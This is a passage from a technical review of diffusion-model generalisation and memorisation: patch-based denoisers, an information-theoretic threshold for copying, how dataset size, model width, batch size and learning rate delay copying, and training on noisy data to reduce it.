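An earlier version of the comparison by Lukoianov and colleagues also included the denoiser of Niedoba and colleagues, which scored 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on CelebA-HQ. Adding equivariance to the Wiener masks did not improve them.

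Kamb and Ganguli's method averages 0.30 on CIFAR-10 in this table, but its median score was 0.90 in their own tests. Comparing an average with a median is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because the scores of individual images varied by only about 0.13. The exact denoiser's scores also differ widely, with a median of 0.48 against Kamb and Ganguli's attention network and an average of −0.55 here, even though it has no patch size to fit. The two sets of scores therefore come from tests too different to rank the theories against each other. Within the table, the masks do best, but their lead over the plain filter is small for digits. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, every formula still scores far below the agreement between two training runs.

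### Patterns that follow the edges of an image

A linear filter treats every image in the same way, but trained networks adapt to the image in front of them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied this adaptation with U-Nets that have no additive constants. The output of such a network equals its matrix of sensitivities at the noisy image, multiplied by that image. Splitting the matrix into its principal patterns e_k gives

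D(x) = Σ_k λ_k (x · e_k) e_k

The network in effect splits the noisy image into a sum of patterns and multiplies each by a factor λ_k. A factor near 1 keeps the pattern, and a factor near 0 removes it. The Wiener filter does the same with fixed patterns and factors, whereas the network's patterns depend on the image. These patterns, called geometry-adaptive harmonic bases, look like waves that run along the edges of objects and across smooth regions.

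Such patterns suit photographs, in which brightness mostly changes gradually except at edges. A few slow waves on each side of an edge can describe the picture, and the network can discard everything else as noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this by training networks on artificial images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, for which theory gives the best possible denoising performance. The networks came close to that performance. Their preference for patterns that suit photographs also helps to explain why networks trained on separate halves of a face collection converged with so few images.

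The preference is wrong for the discs and shuffled faces. The best possible denoiser has an expected squared error of σ² times the sum of the factors. The discs vary in only five ways, so at low noise the denoiser needs only five factors near 1, and its error should be about 5σ² for the whole image, regardless of the number of pixels. The networks also kept extra wave-like patterns, which left more noise than that.

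The shuffled faces directly test the claim about image statistics. Shuffling only relabels the pixels, so the Wiener filter does exactly as well as before. The network does much worse, so it does not learn all correlations with equal ease. Together with the W experiment, this suggests that correlations in the images determine which distant pixels are useful, while the architecture determines how easily a network can learn to use them. The W added one simple link to otherwise normal photographs, whereas shuffling scattered all the links between neighbouring pixels at once.

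### Where copying gives way to new images

A model that works from patches can still reproduce its training images, because a large enough patch identifies the image it came from. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (July 2026), Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli calculate how large the patch must be. Their Bayesian information restricted diffusion (BIRD) models estimate each pixel from a patch or any other restricted view of the noisy image. The estimate is again an average over training images, weighted by how probable each image is given that view.

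Let I be the mutual information between the restricted view and the clean image, and let n be the number of training images. The entropy of the weights measures how widely they are spread. For many images and views with many numbers, Hunt and colleagues prove that

- if I is less than ln n, the entropy is ln n − I, and the model generalises
- if I is greater than ln n, the entropy is 0, and the model copies

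For example, 50,000 training images give ln n = 10.8 nats. If a patch carries 4 nats, the entropy is 6.8 nats, and the estimate averages over roughly 900 (e^6.8) images. If it carries 11 nats, a single image receives nearly all the weight.

The critical patch is the one whose information equals ln n. If the pixel values are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, each carries ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats, so the critical patch grows as the noise σ increases. The table gives the critical patch for 50,000 colour images.

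| Noise level | Information per number | Numbers needed | Side of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.347 nats | 31 | 3 pixels |
| 4s | 0.030 nats | 357 | 11 pixels |
| 12s | 0.0035 nats | 3,127 | 32 pixels |

The last row covers a whole CIFAR-10 image and agrees with the collapse noise level from Biroli and colleagues' formula, which this theory generalises. Real pixels are correlated, so each one adds less information than the table assumes, and Hunt and colleagues prove that the true critical patch is at least as large as the table gives. A patch denoiser can therefore avoid copying throughout sampling by using smaller patches as the noise falls.

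The critical patch size is also usually the best size. Larger patches lead to copying, and smaller ones leave out useful pixels. In one example at σ = 1, the denoiser did best on a test image with patches seven pixels wide. With five-pixel patches it did poorly on both test and training images, and with 15-pixel patches it restored the training image perfectly but did poorly on the test image.

To test the boundary, Hunt and colleagues computed the entropy of the weights for 5×5-pixel patches at varying noise levels. For two artificial distributions, ln n minus the entropy followed the predicted information and then levelled off at ln n. Nobody can calculate the information exactly for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so they used an upper bound based on the data's covariance, which makes the test less exact. The measured curves stayed close to or below this bound. For MNIST and greyscale versions of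 CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the numerically computed critical patch size was generally very close to the one the bound predicted.

This result also means that a model needs less data. Natural images have nearly the same statistics at every scale, and the patch needed for good denoising grows with noise at almost the same rate as the critical patch. Hunt and colleagues find that ln n must grow in proportion to the image's side length raised to a power ε, which is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If 50,000 images were enough at 32 pixels, a model would need 50,000², or 2.5 billion, at 1,024 pixels with ε at 0.2, and about 4.4 million with ε at 0.1. These figures are rough because the theory does not fix the constants, but the same calculation for whole-image comparison gave a number with hundreds of digits.

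The theorem concerns patch denoisers, so its relevance to trained networks depends on a separate comparison. Hunt and colleagues trained U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and compared their outputs with those of patch denoisers started from the same noise. The match peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data, with a median r² between 0.85 and 0.93, then slowly declined. With all three methods, models trained on separate halves of the data also gave nearly the same images at this stage. The theory may describe what networks with attention learn first, but it does not predict when a network trained for longer will begin to copy. It also leaves out other biases, such as the tendency towards linear denoisers.

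### Testing which account applies

To separate the effect of architecture from that of image statistics, a tester can change one and keep the other fixed:

1. Train two architectures, such as a U-Net and a transformer, on the same images. Train each one twice from different starting weights.
2. Generate images from the same noise with a deterministic sampler, and compare them pair by pair.
3. Measure the sensitivity field of several output pixels at several noise levels, including pixels near the border.
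4. Keep one architecture and change the data, either by adding a correlation between distant pixels or by shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image. Retrain and repeat the measurements.
5. Compute the exact denoiser, the Wiener filter and a patch denoiser for each dataset, and compare their outputs with those of the networks.

| Change | Expected if architecture dominates | Expected if image statistics dominate | Result so far |
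|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net to transformer, same photographs | Different sensitivity fields | Similar fields | Similar on CIFAR-10 |
| U-Net to ResNet, same faces | Different images | Similar images | The ResNet's faces were less orderly |
| Faint W added, same U-Net | Field stays a compact patch | Field takes the shape of the W | The W appeared |
| Pixels shuffled, same network | Worse denoising | Equal denoising | Much worse |

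The second training run in step 1 provides the baseline for the comparison. In Lukoianov and colleagues' tests, two U-Nets that differed only in their starting weights agreed with an r² of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, so a transformer that matched a U-Net at 0.85 would show no effect of architecture. The networks should also be at the same stage of training, because agreement with the patch denoisers changes during training. If the tester fits patch sizes to a network, the final comparison should use starting noise that was not used in the fitting.

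Architectures that generate similar images may still behave differently on other inputs. A tester can check for this by repeating step 2 with the models filling in missing parts of a picture, where Zhang and colleagues' U-Nets and transformers gave different results.

The experiments on locality used images of at most 80 by 80 pixels and networks that denoise pixels directly. Stable Diffusion and many other large models denoise a compressed code, in which each position stands for a block of pixels. For those models, a tester should measure sensitivity and correlation between positions in the code, because a small patch of the code can cover a large part of the final image.

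## Dataset size, model size and training length as causes

Locality helps explain what a network generates before it starts copying, but not when copying starts. That depends heavily on the number of training images, the size of the network and the length of training. In Majhi and Bagchi's small models, copying almost disappeared when the training set grew from 500 to 1,000 images, but partly returned when training lasted three times as long.

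### The training set size at which copying stops

Limited capacity is one explanation for why models copy less as the training set grows. The exact solution contains every training image, so a network needs enough parameters to store them all to reproduce it, and a large training set can exceed that capacity. Yoon and colleagues found that models copied when the training set was small relative to the network and produced new images when it was large, and concluded that copying and generalising are mutually exclusive. Gu and colleagues measure capacity as the largest training set on which a trained model still behaves almost like the exact solution. This size depends on the data, the network and the training procedure, so no single number of images prevents copying in every model.

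Memorisation also depends on labels, even random ones, and the exact solution suggests why. A model that receives a label only has to average over the training images with that label, which is about 5,000 images if 50,000 are split among ten labels. If every image has its own label, the best estimate at every noise level is that image, and the network only has to learn which label belongs to which image. Kaiser and Kollmann sorted CIFAR-10 into varying numbers of classes by visual similarity and retrained the model each time. As the number of classes increased, the gap between held-out and training loss grew and moved to higher noise levels.

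In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) predict where the threshold lies by comparing the losses of two models, one that has learned the true distribution and one that stores as many examples as its parameters allow. They propose that training leads to whichever model has the lower loss.

For example, suppose that the generalising model has a loss of 1 on every image, and that the copying model can store 900 images, with a loss of 0 on those and 5 on the rest. With 1,000 training images, the copying model's average loss is 0.5, which is lower than the generalising model's. With 2,000 images it is 2.75, which is higher. The two models have equal loss at 1,125 images. In experiments on artificial data, the crossover calculated by Buchanan and colleagues predicted where trained models switched between copying and generalising.

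### Good samples come before copies

A capacity threshold applies only if training runs long enough for the network to use its capacity. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) tracked U-Nets throughout training on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. At many points, they computed FID against held-out faces and used the ratio rule to count copies among 10,000 outputs.

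A network with 4 million parameters reached its best FID after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 faces, the outputs at 100,000 steps clearly differed from their nearest training images, while those at 1.62 million steps were near-copies.

Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the network's width, the number of channels in its layers. Both times were inversely proportional to width. The table applies their scaling rules to three cases.

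| Width | Training images | Good samples from step | Copies from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 94,000 | 310,000 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 47,000 | 150,000 |
| 32 | 8,192 | 94,000 | 2.5 million |

Training on eight times as many images makes copying start eight times later but doesn't change when samples become good. The period in which a developer can safely stop training therefore grows from about 210,000 steps to 2.4 million. Doubling the model's width halves both the time to good samples and the time to copying, so their ratio depends only on the number of images. By these rules, the two times coincide at about 300 images, and a model trained on fewer would start copying before its samples were good.

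A threshold measured at one point in training therefore depends on both the network's capacity and how long it has trained. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the number of images needed to prevent copying rose as training continued, then levelled off by about 2 million steps. They take the final value as the network's capacity limit, meaning that with more images the network cannot represent the empirical score however long it trains.

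With a fixed batch size, a network sees each image less often in a given number of steps when the training set is larger, which could by itself explain why copying starts later. To check this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole training set at every step, so that after the same number of steps every model had seen each of its images equally often. The number of steps before copying began was still proportional to the number of images.

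Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportional delay in both image and language models. When they trained models on artificial data generated by a simple grammar, the models learned progressively deeper grammar rules before they began to copy their training data.

### Why copying takes longer to learn

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the empirical score at low noise. This score has a smooth part, close to the true score, and a sharply varying part that depends on the particular training examples. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. With more examples, the sharp part becomes more irregular and takes longer to fit.

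They worked this out for a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer. Such a network learns separate patterns, each at its own speed. After training time τ, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λτ) of a pattern with strength λ. The strengths are the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how the first layer's outputs vary together over the noisy training set.

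When the network has many more parameters than there are training examples, and there are many more examples than dimensions, the patterns fall into two groups by strength. The strong patterns depend only on the covariance of the source distribution. The weak ones encode the particular training examples, and are weaker by a factor of roughly n/d, the number of examples divided by the dimension.

Suppose the strong patterns have strength 1 and the weak ones d/n. At τ = 3, the network has learned 95 per cent of the strong patterns, regardless of training set size. It has also learned 31 per cent of the weak ones with eight examples per dimension, but only 5 per cent with 64. More data also makes the early solution more accurate. In simulations, its distance from the true score shrank roughly as n^−0.59, so eight times the data would leave about 29 per cent of the error.

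Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the weak patterns to adding noise to each image repeatedly. With one noisy copy per image, denoising is an ordinary regression problem and these patterns are absent. With several copies, they appear and encode the noise directions that distinguish copies of the same image. Learning them makes the network vary sharply around each training example, which leads to copying. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) also links harmful overfitting to the many noise draws per example.

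The same theory predicts the order in which the strong patterns appear. The network first learns a linear approximation of the score, then a quadratic one, and so on up to the highest degree the amount of data allows. Ignoring constants, it learns degree p at time d^(p−1) and the example-specific patterns at time n/d. With d = 100 dimensions and n = 50,000 examples, it learns linear patterns at a time of about 1, quadratic ones at about 100 and example-specific ones at about 500. This training set is too small for the network to learn cubic patterns, which would need about a million examples.

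To test the link to copying, Urfin and colleagues used an infinitely wide convolutional network, for which they could compute the patterns directly. They generated faces using only the strongest patterns. As they included more, FID improved at about the same number of patterns for all training set sizes, but copying began at a number proportional to the number of training images. With 3,072 faces and an intermediate number of patterns, the outputs differed from the training images in gender, hairstyle and accessories. With all the patterns, every output reproduced a training image.

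The theory covers very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, but the two groups also appeared in an ordinary U-Net trained on 256 faces. They persisted while the share of copies rose from zero to 86 per cent.

### Model size, batch size and learning rate

Marion and Wu varied four settings one at a time in U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10. They tracked the training step at which held-out and training loss separate, and the smallest distance between generated and real images reached before that step.

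| Setting increased | Losses separate | Best fidelity before that |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, 2,048 to 16,384 | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Parameters, 3 million to 201 million | Sooner | Better |
| Batch size, 16 to 128 | Sooner, in proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate, 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Later than a proportional speed-up would give | Better |

More images and more parameters both improved fidelity but had opposite effects on overfitting, so the ratio of network size to dataset size cannot describe both fidelity and overfitting. Once copying had started, it increased more slowly with larger training sets, while batch size hardly affected the rate of increase.

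The first and third rows together imply that overfitting began after a fixed number of passes through the data, since at a batch size of 16 one pass takes 128 steps for 2,048 images and 1,024 steps for 16,384. We would expect this if repetition caused copying. But when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, the number of passes before copying grew with the dataset, which is evidence against repetition as the cause. Marion and Wu used Adam, which adapts its step size to each parameter, while Bonnaire and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent with momentum. The optimiser or the batch size may account for the difference. In both studies, eight times the data delays the onset about eightfold at a fixed batch size.

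Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taking a Big Step* why a high learning rate could prevent copying altogether. Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, each step halves the distance and lands on the other side. With h = 25, each step makes the distance one and a half times as large, so training cannot settle there. The minimum corresponding to the empirical score is usually very sharp, so large steps keep the network away from it. This theory covers only where training ends, but in Marion and Wu's sweeps a high learning rate already helped during training.

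Their default run also showed the second dip in FID described earlier, which is still unexplained. Marion and Wu see a similar dip in Bonnaire and colleagues' results on CelebA, most clearly for 1,024 faces. Between the two low points, the model had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the real one. This makes early stopping harder, because a developer who stops when FID first rises may miss a better model that is not yet copying.

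### Overfitting the loss without copying

In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, the training and test losses consistently separated before the first copies appeared, so a network can overfit its loss for some time and still generate new faces.

Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* that the two can be very far apart. They study extremely wide networks whose weights barely change during training, with about as many training examples as data dimensions. The table describes the denoiser at a new noisy point for d-dimensional data with mean zero and variance v per dimension.

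| Training time | Estimate at a new noisy point | Average squared error per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| About d | The input, shrunk to suit the covariance of the data | Lowest |
| A higher power of d | The average example | v |
| Longer than any power of d | The nearest training example | 2v |

In the second row, the network returns the average example almost everywhere, but it has learned a small correction near each training example that makes it return that example. Noisy copies of the training examples fall where these corrections apply, so the training loss is almost zero. New points fall outside these regions, where the network's output no longer reflects the covariance it had learned. In the third row, the error doubles because the nearest training example is almost unrelated to the correct answer.

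Sampling also doesn't reach the corrections, because in high dimension d a path that starts from random noise stays almost perpendicular to every training example. The typical cosine of the angle is about 1/√d, or 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 image. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that, for training times up to a little beyond d, the sampler behaves as if the corrections did not exist. This range includes times when the training loss is already close to zero.

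The outputs are new, but they follow a Gaussian distribution that reflects only the covariance of the data. If the network returned the average example at every noise level, every run would end close to that average. Overfitting without copying can therefore produce new outputs with very little fidelity. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove more generally that a model cannot have low loss on both training and new examples unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

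The theory leaves out much of what matters for photographs. It assumes that the data spread through all dimensions, that each noise level has a separate model, and that the models learn no new internal features. Ordinary U-Nets generate far more than Gaussian patterns, and they start copying after a moderate number of steps.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues cite experiments by Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) as evidence that real models can overfit and still generate new samples. *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, the first version of *Beyond Sample Copying*, reports that the gap in denoising error between training and held-out images also appears in DINOv2 features and in an FID-type distance between a set of original images and their single-step reconstructions. When Kaiser and Kollmann generated images from pure noise instead, the gap in the FID-type distance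 stayed flat or shrank. They concluded that models overfit on noisy training images, but that sampling paths mostly pass through other regions.

The result for generated images is weaker than it looks, because the triangle inequality keeps that gap small even if the model copies. The single-step test doesn't have this problem, because it compares each set of originals with its own reconstructions. Neither version of the study counts copies, so the lag that Bonnaire and colleagues measured is better evidence.

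Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that outputs can become more specific to the training set without any sign of this in the held-out loss. Stopping when the training and held-out losses separate therefore guards against widespread copying but not against every bias towards the training data.

### How much training time explains

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled why large diffusion models don't copy. The training time at which copying begins grows in proportion to the dataset, so for most practical models it exceeds any reasonable training budget. They want researchers to study what a model learns before that point. Urfin and colleagues, writing four months later, still call it unclear how such large networks generate new images without memorising. The two papers disagree only in part, because Urfin and colleagues accept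 that good generation begins before copying and ask what causes the gap between the two times.

The proportional delay is well supported for training sets of up to about 30,000 small images. Stable Diffusion trained on more than two billion images, over 60,000 times as many, and Marion and Wu present applying the rule at that scale as a conjecture. The delay plausibly explains why such models rarely copy an ordinary image, but it is an average over the dataset, and a model may memorise duplicated or isolated images much sooner.

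Training time also can't be used to predict which new images a model will produce. If training stops early, the network could fill gaps correctly, add extra fingers or produce a blur, depending on its architecture and training data.

A developer can estimate when copying will start for a particular model:

1. Train the same network on random subsets of two sizes, such as 2,048 and 4,096 images, with the batch size and learning rate planned for the full run.
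2. Generate samples at regular intervals and record the step at which copies first appear.
3. Check that doubling the data roughly doubles this step.
4. Multiply up to the full dataset, and stop training well before the result.
5. Search the final model's outputs for duplicated and isolated training images, which it may copy earlier.

If copies appeared at 300,000 steps with 2,048 images and at 600,000 with 4,096, scaling in proportion to dataset size would give an estimate of about 7.3 million steps for 50,000 images. This estimate is cautious if the full dataset exceeds the network's capacity, because copying might then never become widespread.

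### Training on noisy data

Developers can also change how they train the model. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, argue that a model needs to memorise only at low noise levels, where it adds fine detail. They add noise to each training image once, at a fixed level s, and keep the noisy copy. At noise levels above s, the network trains only on these copies, with further noise added. Below s, it trains on the clean images as usual.

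The network can still learn the right denoiser from noisy images, because the effect of the added noise is known. If E(x) is the best estimate of the stored noisy image, given a point x at noise level σ, the estimate of the clean image is

D(x; σ) = (σ² E(x) − s² x) / (σ² − s²)

For example, with s = 1, σ = 2, x = 3 and E(x) = 2.25, the clean estimate is (9 − 3)/3 = 2. With unlimited data, this estimate equals the ordinary denoiser's. With a finite training set, the exact solution above s leads towards the stored noisy images instead of the clean ones, so the network is never trained on the clean details at the noise levels where sampling determines the overall picture. Shah and colleagues report much less copying with no loss of image quality, for models with and without text prompts.

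The method does not completely remove the cause of copying, because it still depends on the network departing from the exact solution. If the network fitted its data exactly at all noise levels, sampling would first reach a stored noisy image, and the low-noise part of the model would then usually denoise it into the original.

Urfin and colleagues suppressed copying by penalising large weights while training a U-Net on 256 faces. They kept adjusting the penalty's strength so that it held back the weak, example-specific patterns but not the general ones. After 10,000 steps, none of the model's outputs were copies, compared with about half without the penalty. The held-out loss was no worse, though it is a poor guide to how good the images looked.
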